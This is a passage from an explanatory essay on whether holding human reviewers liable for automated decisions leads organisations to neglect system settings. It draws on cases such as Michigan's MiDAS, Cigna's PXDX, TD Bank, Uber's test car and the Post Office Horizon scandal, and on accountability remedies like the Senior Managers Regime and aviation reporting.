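Seeing the result of each decision may not solve the problem. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians learned each patient's outcome immediately.

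They gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the "highly sensitive" label and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

The physicians' own treatment decisions had made the labels look right. At these treatment rates, a physician would see about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover, but only about 14 of the 30 others, because more of the others went untreated. She could have found the fault only by comparing treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. A benefits caseworker could be misled in the same way if she asked more questions about flagged claims and so found more reasons to refuse them.

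In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still rated it at 68 and 47. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable, since the physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no other information about the patients. Real reviewers often know much more.

### When one reviewer can find the fault

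Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring an AI system as signal detection, which is possible only if the relevant clues are present and the person has enough time to notice them. Large faults give clearer signals. If the error rate in the earlier example had jumped from 2% to 20%, the reviewer would have seen about ten errors a month instead of one and would not have needed anyone else's records.

Call workers at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline often corrected for wrong risk scores, but they had unusually good clues to the errors. The wrong scores, in data from August 2016 to December 2017, came from a glitch that made some database queries return zeros, which could leave part of a family's history out of the model's inputs. Of the reports that should have required a supervisor's approval to close, workers sent about the same share for investigation whatever score they saw, even when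 the displayed risk of a child's removal was more than 12 points too low.

Later events suggest the workers were right. Among investigated reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the agency accepted for services more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. The workers were worse at recognising scores that were too high, except among the very highest scores.

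De-Arteaga and colleagues give two main reasons for this success. The workers could listen to the call and open the original records, which still contained the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without it. Workers who start after such a tool is introduced may not do as well. The workers also handled calls with low scores, so they could help a family whose score was wrongly low. A reviewer who sees only flagged cases would never have seen that family's case.

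Apparently, none of this led the workers to the glitch itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that showing workers the model's inputs to help them find it could also have discouraged them from opening the original records. An analyst who pulled all the low-scoring reports that workers had sent for investigation might have found the glitch by noticing how many had zeros where the records showed a long history.

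A reviewer can also detect a pattern if she sees enough cases and knows what is normal. An example from outside automation is the case of Harold Shipman, a British family doctor convicted in January 2000 of murdering 15 of his patients. Doctors at the practice across the road countersigned cremation forms for his patients. They could have learned little from one form, but they saw many and could compare the number with deaths among their own patients. According to the Shipman Inquiry, one of these doctors, Linda Reynolds, told the coroner in March 1998 that she and her partners were worried about the number and circumstances of his patients' deaths.

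A reviewer can sometimes detect a faulty method from a single file, if they know what the rule ought to be. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with an average of their annual pay. Suppose a man earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaged over 26 fortnights, his pay is A$1,000 a fortnight, so he seems to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight for which he truthfully reported nothing. The arithmetic is correct, so a reviewer has to know that benefits depend on what a person earned in each fortnight to see that the method is wrong.

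Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in the scheme, saw this. In early 2016 she began writing to her supervisor and an internal help desk with concerns about debts based on averaged income, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. Her warnings went unheeded, according to The Canberra Times, and she retired in mid-2017.

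## When reviewers answer for single cases, does anyone examine the system's settings?

Someone often examines the settings, but usually not anyone with the power to change them. Auditors and lawyers criticised TD Bank and the US Board of Veterans' Appeals for years, with little effect. Holding reviewers responsible for single decisions may contribute to this neglect, but the known cases aren't enough to prove it. Tight budgets, heavy workloads and reviewers' lack of authority often explain the neglect better.

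### A randomised test with human judges

The best-designed study covers decisions made entirely by people. When the Department of Veterans Affairs refuses a veteran's claim for benefits, usually for a disability, the veteran can appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, where about 90 judges decide the cases. Between 2003 and 2016, the Board's staff lawyers checked a random 5–10% of the judges' draft opinions for legal errors. When they found one, they wrote the judge a memo so that the judge could correct the opinion before the veteran received it.

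*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used records of nearly 600,000 cases to compare opinions selected for quality review with the rest. Quality review had no appreciable effect on how many veterans appealed to the courts or how many cases the appeals court sent back to the Board. The estimates were precise, so the study is unlikely to have missed a large benefit.

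However, the lawyers checked opinions that the judges had already drafted. If the possibility of a check made judges more careful, it would have improved every draft, selected or not, and the comparison would not show that effect. The study therefore tests whether a second check removes errors, not whether judges write better opinions because they expect to answer for them. The judges also risked a critical memo rather than damages.

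Ho and colleagues conclude that the programme was probably ineffective by design. The Board used the same checks to calculate an "accuracy rate", the share of opinions without an error, so every error the lawyers flagged lowered the rate. For over a decade, the Board told Congress that the rate was between 91% and 95%.

*New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that VA's general counsel questioned the figure in 2010. In 2017, about 100 of the Board's staff lawyers told Congress they had lost confidence in its management. When veterans appealed opinions that the checkers had passed as error-free, the court reversed or sent back about three-quarters of them.

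The court's return rate for appealed opinions may not apply to the Board's other opinions, because veterans tend to appeal the decisions they have the best chance of overturning. If they appealed 80 of every 1,000 opinions and the court returned 60, the other 940 might all be sound. It is better to compare the Board's and the court's reviews of the same decisions. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article by two of the researchers, says the Board's checkers found defective reasoning only one-sixth as often as the court did.

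The Board has a partial defence. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony to Congress from its audit office, the GAO, reports Board officials' explanation that the court mostly returns cases because the Board judge's reasoning is inadequately explained, a standard that no statute defines. In many of these cases, the two sides' lawyers agree to send the case back and no court judge examines it. The Board's own checkers counted only errors that they considered "undebatable", out of respect for the judges' independence. This is a reasonable rule for correcting a colleague, but it means that a debatable mistake goes uncounted even when many judges make it.

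The GAO found that the Board had not fully analysed the causes of its most common errors or of the cases the court returned. Errors about the Board's jurisdiction fell from about 20% of all errors to 4% in a year, and officials didn't know why. The Board also didn't track whether judges corrected the errors in the memos, and it had lost the original error data for two of the four years the auditors examined.

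The GAO also recommended studying whether judges decide similar cases consistently. The Board refused, saying that judges should be free from pressure. The GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), with updates up to October 2024, reports that the Board had started recording judges' responses to the memos, but that all four of the GAO's recommendations were still open. The GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) had already noted that nobody assessed consistency systematically.

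### Four automated systems

Nobody has run a comparable study of an automated system. The next best evidence comes from court records, official investigations and, for the insurers, journalists who obtained internal documents.

| System | Who answered for single decisions | Setting at issue | Who could change it | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan's fraud detection, 2013–15 | Agency staff, whose names appeared on the cases they handled | Averaged wages, and a finding of fraud for not replying | Agency managers and their contractors | A lawsuit, then federal and state audits |
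| Denials at Cigna and UnitedHealth | The insurers' doctors | A list of approved tests, and a predicted length of stay | Company executives | Journalists and patients |
| TD Bank's transaction monitoring | Branch staff and analysts | Which transactions the system checked | Senior managers | A criminal investigation |
| Uber's test car, 2018 | The safety driver | How the software tracked pedestrians and delayed braking | Uber's engineers and managers | A death |

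### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS to find and penalise claimants who had committed fraud. *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (Lawson, 2020), a federal judge's order in a lawsuit against agency officials and contractors, describes the system's rules in detail.

If an employer reported only a worker's total pay for a quarter, one MiDAS rule divided it equally among the 13 weeks, much as Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged annual pay. A woman who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks, lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight would seem to have hidden $500 in wages in each of those eight weeks.

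Under another rule, MiDAS sent suspected claimants a questionnaire and recorded them as having deliberately lied if they didn't reply within 10 days (14 by post). Many had stopped claiming long before and had no reason to look for a message from the agency. The form asked why claimants believed they were entitled to benefits, and the software classed anyone who ticked "I needed the money" as guilty of fraud, even if they had denied giving false information. The penalty could be four times the overpayment. The agency demanded $7,095 from one claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, plus a penalty of $28,380.

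After it stopped making these findings automatically in August 2015, the agency reviewed them. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for people who had not appealed:

| How the agency originally decided the case | Cases | Share of fraud findings it later reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
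| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The better-known error rate of 93%, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported, came from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

Human involvement seems to have helped a great deal, but the comparison is rough. Cases weren't assigned to investigators at random, so the ones they handled may have been stronger from the start. The reviewers also overturned every finding that rested only on a claimant's failure to reply, which would count heavily against the automated group. The line between the groups is uncertain too, because the agency estimated in court that only about 15% of its findings might count as fully automated in the claimants' sense. Most people whose fraud findings the agency reversed had been overpaid, but not because they had tried to cheat.

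A reversal rate of 44% is still very high for cases that a person had looked at. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), explains most of it. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them. In 72% of the reversals, the original decision had relied on averaged wages. This one setting accounts for about 4,950 wrong or unsupported findings, or a third of the cases reviewed. If those findings had been sound, the reversal rate would have been about 13%.

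More careful work on each file might have prevented some of the other reversals. In 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, and in another 7.5% it used information that had arrived after the original decision. An investigator could also have asked the employer for weekly wages, although the agency says employers often didn't provide them. But Lawson notes that staff could decide cases using the same "logic trees" as the software. An investigator who followed them correctly would reproduce the fault.

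Staff had apparently sensed that something was wrong with fraud findings before MiDAS existed. They were reluctant to accuse claimants of fraud because they thought it was too harsh. CSG, one of the contractors, recommended automation partly to "reverse" this culture. The staff's reluctance may sometimes have protected claimants who cheated, but it could also have prompted managers to ask whether the penalties made sense.

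The agency acted only after claimants sued in April 2015. That November, a federal report criticised the averaging and the findings based on a lack of response. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state reassigned the agency's director in January 2017.

The courts struggled to treat the fault as a single problem. Lawson refused to let Cahoo and her fellow plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected, partly because claimants had gone through the system in different ways. According to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, an appeals court granted immunity to the two remaining agency supervisors in 2023 because no clearly established law made the forms and notices inadequate in these circumstances. Claimants did better in a separate state-court class action, which Michigan settled for $20 million.

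### Doctors who signed insurers' denials

Some American states allow only licensed clinicians to deny care. Doctors signed the denials at Cigna, a large health insurer, but the news organisation ProPublica reported in March 2023 that these doctors had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The reviews took about 100 hours in total, compared with the 25,000 hours they would have taken at five minutes per request.

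The software, called PXDX, compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses Cigna would cover it for. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, the software put the request in a batch, and a doctor could reject the whole batch without opening a patient's file. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took about ten seconds to reject 50 requests. Executives decided which tests to add to the list, and when the company assessed one addition, it estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

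Cigna says that PXDX is simple sorting software for common, inexpensive procedures, that it does not use AI, and that the reviews happen after treatment. We can't tell how many of the denials were wrong without a random sample of them. Whatever the number, a doctor's signature on a batch of 50 denials is not evidence that she considered either the patients or the list.

UnitedHealth's nH Predict algorithm estimates how long an elderly patient will need to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers at a subsidiary had told employees to keep stays within 1% of the prediction. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that would be a margin of about five hours. If the report is right, the harmful setting was the target rather than the algorithm, because an inaccurate estimate does little damage when employees are free to ignore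 it. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide and that doctors decide on coverage using the criteria of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

Patients' families sued in November 2023. They claim that the algorithm has an error rate of 90%, a figure that spread widely online again in September 2026. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were overturned, and by the families' account only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180, and nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 were wrong.

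A Senate investigation provides better evidence that something changed. It found that UnitedHealth's insurance arm refused 10.9% of requests for this kind of care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The rise could have several causes, including changes in who applied and in company policy.

Neither UnitedHealth nor Cigna has had to defend its system at trial, as far as the public record shows. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the families argue that the company broke its contracts, which said clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, adds that the company has since had to turn over internal information. In March 2025 a judge in California let part of a similar suit against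 Cigna continue, including an argument that its health plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary.

Both suits therefore depend heavily on whether a doctor really made the decision. An insurer could meet that standard by giving its doctors more time, without changing the list or the target. But the families' lawyers need internal documents to prove their case, and these may show who chose the settings and why.

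### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to launder money and to breaking the law meant to prevent it, and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. The bank's software flagged suspicious transactions, analysts investigated them one by one, and branch staff were supposed to report customers who behaved suspiciously.

According to the Justice Department, the software did not monitor domestic electronic transfers between bank accounts, most cheques or several other kinds of transaction. This left 92% of the bank's transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. Those transactions produced no alerts, so an analyst who judged every alert correctly still could not have caught a problem in them.

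Unlike the caseworkers in Michigan, people at TD Bank who knew about the gaps had some standing to complain. The bank's internal auditors and its regulators repeatedly raised concerns about the monitoring. Employees joked in messages that the bank was an easy target for criminals. But senior managers insisted on flat budgets even as the bank and its risks grew, and the monitoring hardly changed between 2014 and 2022.

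Prosecutors also charged individual employees. In one scheme, a money launderer gave branch staff gift cards worth more than $57,000 while moving more than $470 million through the bank. It was right to prosecute anyone who took bribes, but the transfers that the software ignored would have gone undetected even if every branch employee had been honest. This is the clearest of the four cases in which people knew about the setting and cost kept it in place. Nothing suggests that they overlooked it because they were worrying about their own liability.

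### Uber's test car

One night in March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she had been looking at her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious American transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software then classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing.

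The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the crash, then waited for a second. Uber had added this delay so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. At 40 miles an hour, a car covers about 18 metres in that time. Volvo, which made the car, had fitted its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever the test software was driving.

Uber had also made Vasquez's job harder. A few months earlier, it had stopped putting a second employee in each car, and its managers rarely watched the video that would have shown whether drivers were paying attention.

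The investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. This makes her an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone. But they also criticised Uber for assessing safety risks inadequately and for failing to keep its drivers attentive, since attention predictably drifts when a machine does nearly all the driving.

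In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

By the time the investigators reported in November 2019, Uber had removed the one-second delay, kept Volvo's braking switched on and put a second person back in its cars. Vasquez had not yet been charged, so prosecuting her didn't stop Uber from fixing the settings. Before the crash, Uber's engineers may have accepted a riskier design because a human would be there to brake. That would have been a mistake about how well people can supervise a car, whether or not the engineers expected that person to be prosecuted.

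### Did liability cause the neglect?

These organisations became famous because they failed. To learn whether individual liability leads to neglected settings, we would also need to know about organisations that hold reviewers liable and maintain their settings, and about those that do neither. Suppose that 20 of 200 organisations with liable reviewers have a badly neglected setting, and so do 20 of 200 organisations without them. Liability would make no difference, but there would still be 20 cases in which liability and neglect occurred together.

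Michigan's worst results came from cases that a computer decided alone, with no reviewer to blame, yet managers left the wage rule in place for almost two years. Managers can therefore neglect a system's settings even when no reviewer is liable, although reviewer liability might still make this more likely.

In most of these cases, the reviewers faced little personal liability. The Board's judges did not pay damages for their mistakes, and the records of the Michigan lawsuits don't suggest that ordinary caseworkers did either. The insurers' doctors could lose their licences, but they probably didn't expect serious scrutiny if they spent only 1.2 seconds on a denial. These cases are therefore better evidence of what happens when reviewers sign off with too little accountability than of what happens when they have too much.

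Workload is often a better explanation than fear of blame for why reviewers don't look beyond single cases. The Board increased its output by 62% in 2018, and judges had to decide 25–30 cases a week, each with thousands of pages of evidence. That leaves about an hour and a half per case in a 40-hour week. One judge told the researchers, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed." A judge with so little time will not study patterns across the whole Board, even if she isn't worried about being blamed.

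Reviewers may also lack the authority to change a system's settings. The safety driver could not edit Uber's software, and Michigan's investigators could not rewrite the logic trees. Even if they had studied the settings, they would still have needed a manager to listen. TD Bank's auditors had the authority to criticise settings but were ignored for years, so that authority isn't enough without the authority to spend money on fixing them.

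A weaker version of the narrowing hypothesis, in which the existence of a human check reassures outsiders, has more support. UnitedHealth answers criticism of its algorithm by saying that doctors make the decisions. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues argue in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that the Board of Veterans' Appeals used its checks to placate Congress with the appearance of accuracy. A legislator who hears that professionals have checked the decisions and found 94% of them correct has less reason to ask how the system works. But this effect comes from publicising the check. It doesn't require reviewers to be liable, and making them liable might not add much to it.

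A better test would follow similar organisations before and after they make reviewers sign for decisions, and count how often they audit or change their thresholds. State laws that allow only doctors to deny insurance coverage take effect at different times, so a researcher could compare insurers in states with and without such a law. California would be a poor choice because its law also requires insurers to review how their tools perform. If insurers there paid more attention to settings, a researcher could not tell which requirement had caused it.

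### People who did expose a fault

Being responsible for single cases can also give people a reason to question the system. Colleen Taylor, the compliance officer who warned about Robodebt's averaging, found the fault through her ordinary work on debts. Robbie Miller, a manager at Uber, emailed executives five days before Herzberg's death to warn that the test cars were having too many accidents and that drivers were not properly trained or supervised. He oversaw operations rather than single journeys, but he had learned about the problem from individual incidents.

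Britain's Post Office scandal is a strong example of personal liability leading people to complain about a system. From 1999 the Post Office installed an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. The independent sub-postmasters who ran most of them had to confirm the accounts it produced, and the Post Office demanded that they cover any shortfall themselves. Faults in Horizon sometimes made it report shortfalls that did not exist. The courts convicted more than 900 people, most of them after prosecutions by the Post Office.

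Sub-postmasters had strong reason to look for the cause of the shortfalls in their accounts, and many did. Alan Bates, who ran a branch in Wales, refused to accept responsibility for shortfalls he couldn't investigate, and the Post Office ended his contract in 2003. Sub-postmasters could also compare the accounts with the cash in front of them, a kind of check that most reviewers lack.

It took until December 2019 for a judge to rule, in a case brought by Alan Bates and 554 others, that bugs in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, could cause shortfalls in branch accounts. The Post Office had told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having trouble, and each could see only their own branch's accounts. Some paid the shortfalls from their savings without contesting them, or pleaded guilty to avoid prison. The threat of personal loss led some subpostmasters to expose the fault and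 others to hide it, while the Post Office, which could have compared thousands of branches, defended the system.

These examples are no more representative than the failures. We know about Taylor, Miller and Bates because they turned out to be right, and nobody has counted the reviewers who raised a false alarm or noticed a fault and kept quiet.

The US Social Security agency, which pays disability benefits, made better use of its reviewers with much less fuss. Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021) explain in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* that by the early 2000s the agency knew that returning wrong decisions to its judges one at a time had hardly changed their behaviour. The reasons for returning decisions stayed largely the same from year to year. In one office, a judge granted 89% of claims while a colleague with similar claimants granted 19%.

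Social Security looked for patterns in the errors that its reviewers found. Some errors recurred because its policy was ambiguous, so it clarified the policy. Ho, Marcus and Ray say that judges' decisions became more accurate and consistent. Ray had been a senior official in the office that handled the appeals, so this is partly an insider's account. Social Security and the Board of Veterans' Appeals both had people checking single decisions, but Social Security also passed their findings to people who could change the rules. By 2024 the Board was asking Social Security for advice on how to do the same.

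## Can liability be placed on the people who choose and monitor the settings?

The people who choose and monitor the settings can be held liable, but regulators have rarely done this, and nobody has measured whether it makes automated decisions more accurate. In 2020 the US Treasury fined a bank executive over a limit on automated alerts, and British regulators can fine senior managers who run their part of a bank carelessly. Lawmakers can also make the organisation pay, free the reviewer from blame, or protect people who report errors. The best evidence is for protected reporting, which produces many more reports, although it is unclear how many accidents it prevents.

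### A cap on alerts

U.S. Bank, one of the largest American banks, used software to flag possible money laundering and had analysts investigate the alerts. It employed too few analysts, so it capped the number of alerts the software could produce. As at TD Bank, some suspicious transactions never reached the analysts.

The bank had evidence that the caps were too low. According to its 2018 settlement with the Justice Department, employees had examined transactions that fell just short of triggering an alert, and 30% to 80% of these led to a report to the authorities. The bank responded by ending the tests and keeping the caps. When it later reviewed old transactions, it generated about 24,000 more alerts and filed more than 2,100 reports.

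In March 2020 FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces the money-laundering rules, fined U.S. Bank's former chief operational risk officer, Michael LaFontaine, $450,000. Two subordinates had told him that the caps made the monitoring inadequate, and staff memos had warned that the team was "stretched dangerously thin". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had also warned the bank several times. BankersOnline's *OCC penalizes former U.S. Bank officer* reports a separate $50,000 penalty from the OCC, whose findings LaFontaine neither admitted nor denied. His spokesman said he had overseen the programme for only part of his time at the bank and had worked hard to follow the rules, according to Fox Business' *Feds hit ex-U.S. Bancorp exec with $450,000 money-laundering fine*.

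A regulator can therefore trace a setting to one person, at least when others have warned that person in writing. Orrick's *Former Bank Executive Assessed $450,000 Penalty* (2020), a law firm's note, contrasts LaFontaine with a compliance officer at the Sparks Nugget casino in Nevada, who documented concerns and faced no action. This gives employees a reason to put their concerns in writing, but it also gives managers a reason to avoid hearing them. To prevent this, a regulator would have to punish a manager as severely for ending a test as for ignoring its result.

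We can learn little about deterrence from one fine. ACFCS, an association of financial-crime specialists, calls the penalty rare and reports that some people doubted it was legal, because they thought only the bank's anti-money-laundering officers and its board were accountable for such gaps. If regulators fined one in 50 managers who keep a cap like this, and each fine was $500,000, the average cost per manager would be $10,000, which a bonus for staying within budget could easily exceed. TD Bank's monitoring hardly changed between 2014 and 2022, so LaFontaine's fine does not seem to have alarmed managers there.

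### Named managers in British finance

The UK's Senior Managers Regime is meant to establish in advance who is responsible. Parliament created it after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators had struggled to show which executives were to blame for their banks' failures. Since March 2016, each senior manager of a bank has had a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, a regulator can fine or ban them, but it has to prove that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. The original law would have made managers prove that they had taken those steps, but the government dropped that part before it took effect.

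The case closest to a bad system setting involves TSB, a bank that moved its customers to a new computer platform in April 2018. The platform failed, leaving many customers unable to use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), one of the two regulators that run the regime, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not done enough to check the supplier's claim that it was ready. TSB paid fines of £48.65 million. The case did not involve automated decisions about customers, but a deployer's manager who accepts a provider's word about a model's accuracy would be in much the same position as Abarca.

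Official evaluations of the regime are favourable, but they are weak evidence. In the PRA's 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. A 2019 review of banks by the other regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, found that firms had taken the regime seriously but often struggled to explain what "reasonable steps" meant in their own business. Firms have a reason to answer their regulator positively, and neither study compared them with similar firms outside the regime. The regime reached most other financial firms only in December 2019, so a researcher could still compare customer complaints at the earlier and later groups before and after each group joined.

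In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed changes meant to halve the regime's administrative burden. The proposals would remove from the statute the separate certification rules for less senior staff, but would keep senior managers' personal responsibility.

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, suggested in May that keeping overall accountability of this kind matters more than checking single decisions. This makes sense for a bank that makes millions of automated decisions, since it could never hire enough people to check them all properly. But a manager can sign a quarterly report on two million decisions as carelessly as a caseworker signs a file, and is even further from the people affected.

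### Making the organisation answer

*Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions* (Mayrhofer, 2025) examines when a business should be liable for a decision that a person and an AI system made together. A victim can usually identify the business more easily than the individual employee. German law makes a business liable for its employees' mistakes only if the business was itself at fault, so Mayrhofer asks what care it owes. The business must select, instruct and supervise its employees and, in principle, its technical systems. It must also coordinate how they work together. A benefits agency could hire a competent caseworker and buy a good model, yet still breach the duty to coordinate by giving her only a minute to review each file.

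The business has to do only what is possible and reasonable. To work out what is reasonable, American courts often use the Learned Hand formula, named after a judge. Someone is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose an agency could test its threshold every year for £50,000. Without the test, there is a 5% chance that a bad threshold will go unnoticed and cause 2,000 wrongful refusals, at a cost of £1,000 each. The expected loss is 0.05 × £2 million, or £100,000, which is more than the cost of the test, so the agency is negligent if it skips it. For a caseworker checking one file with a 0.5% chance of a £1,000 error, the expected loss is £5. If her time costs £1 a minute, the formula requires no more than five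 minutes of checking. The agency's duty under the formula is much heavier because a threshold affects thousands of people at once.

Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* uses the formula to propose duties for deployers and developers. Deployers would have to design the reviewer's job around what people can do, and train her on how the system fails. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume the developer negligent unless it showed that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. Deployers would report serious failures and near misses to a central database, and once a type of failure had appeared there often enough, other companies could not call it unforeseeable.

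The database is probably the most useful part of this proposal, because it would reveal patterns that no single deployer could see. The presumption is riskier, because a developer could follow a standard, keep all the paperwork and still sell a system with a badly chosen default threshold. It is also uncertain whether some of the proposed job designs would help. Htin suggests, for example, that a judge might record her reasoning before she sees a risk score, but physicians who classified heart sounds before seeing the AI's answer were no more accurate than those who saw the answer first.

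Penalties on organisations don't always get a setting fixed either. In 2018 FinCEN and other authorities penalised U.S. Bank $185 million for failures that included the alert caps. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, a broker-dealer agreed to a consent order about its automated monitoring in the same year but did not fix the faults, and more than 50,000 foreign-currency transfers worth over $10 billion went unmonitored. FinCEN then fined it $125 million, a record for a broker-dealer. Many other firms may have repaired their systems after one penalty, but successful repairs are rarely reported.

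### Freeing the person at the controls

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects the "user-in-charge" of a self-driving car, the person sitting in a position to control it while it drives itself. She commits no offence if the car drives dangerously. A government-authorised company is responsible for how the car drives, and regulators can fine it or order it to compensate people. The company can also commit a crime by withholding safety information from regulators.

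The immunity doesn't cover unpaid tolls or illegal parking, and the user loses it if she tampers with the car to make it drive itself where it isn't allowed to. Most importantly, the car can signal her to take over, and her immunity ends when the time allowed for this runs out.

The Act removes her duty to watch the road as well as the blame for failing to do so, which makes it a poor model for most reviewers. If DWP promised its caseworkers that they would never be blamed but still relied on them to catch the model's errors, the caseworkers would have less reason to check, and nobody else would do it. The Act's approach makes sense where a system is good enough to run without a reviewer, or where reviews are so rushed that they achieve nothing.

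A driver can still be exposed when the car asks her to take over. In the experiment by Beckers and colleagues, people blamed a driver who had only just received such a request when the car crashed. Under the Act, her liability would depend on how much time the rules gave her to respond. The Act should be fully implemented in the second half of 2027, according to the law firm CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, so there is no evidence yet on whether the immunity changes how companies design these cars.

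The Act's immunity covers criminal offences, not compensation. Under a separate British law from 2018, the car's insurer pays people injured while the car was driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. A victim can therefore receive money without first finding out whether a sensor, a software update or a passenger caused the crash. No comparable insurance exists for someone who wrongly loses a welfare payment.

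### Reports that don't lead to punishment

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A controller had cleared the plane for its approach. The crew thought this meant they could descend, but controllers understood the clearance differently. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

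This system-level error looked like a pilot's error, and a report about a single flight could have revealed it. In 1976 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, set up a reporting system and asked NASA to run it. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or pilots with a violation in the previous five years. NASA has no power to punish anyone, and it removes names before it shares a report.

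Legal protection can greatly increase the reporting of mistakes. After Denmark passed a law in 2001 that shielded air traffic controllers who reported their mistakes, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. Mistakes surely did not rise sixtyfold, so most had previously gone unreported. The effect on accidents is much harder to measure because, while flying has become far safer since the 1970s, aircraft, training and collision-warning equipment have improved too.

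A similar scheme for reviewers would let a caseworker admit that she had been refusing flagged claims without reading the files, or report that she kept seeing the same odd referral. She may have less reason to report than a pilot, who could die if the problem isn't fixed. Her employer could encourage her by telling her what happened to each report, since few people will keep reporting if they never get a reply.

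People who report problems also need protection from their managers. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who wrote an anonymous letter to the bank. This is perhaps the best use of managers' personal liability so far, because the fine punishes something a manager plainly chose to do, and a court does not have to decide whether a threshold was reasonable.

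### Testing the human check before launch

Ben Green, whose criticism of human oversight policies helped inspire the narrowing hypothesis, developed an alternative in a 2022 article. He examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable.

Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all for that type of decision and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The people who want the system would bear the burden of proof while they could still change it or give it up.

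DWP could have tested its advances model in this way by giving caseworkers invented requests, including some honest ones that the model had wrongly flagged. If they had refused 40% of those, DWP would have known before launch that a caseworker's decision was a poor safeguard. DWP would also need to repeat the test after launch, because caseworkers who know they are in a trial may be unusually alert, and their attention may fade once the system has been right for a year.

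Delay can also do harm, because an agency that has to wait two years for approval keeps using its current process, which may be worse than the algorithm. For example, many of the judges who overrode a bail algorithm made worse decisions than the algorithm would have made. Green's first condition should therefore cover how the algorithm compares with the current process, as well as the algorithm's flaws.

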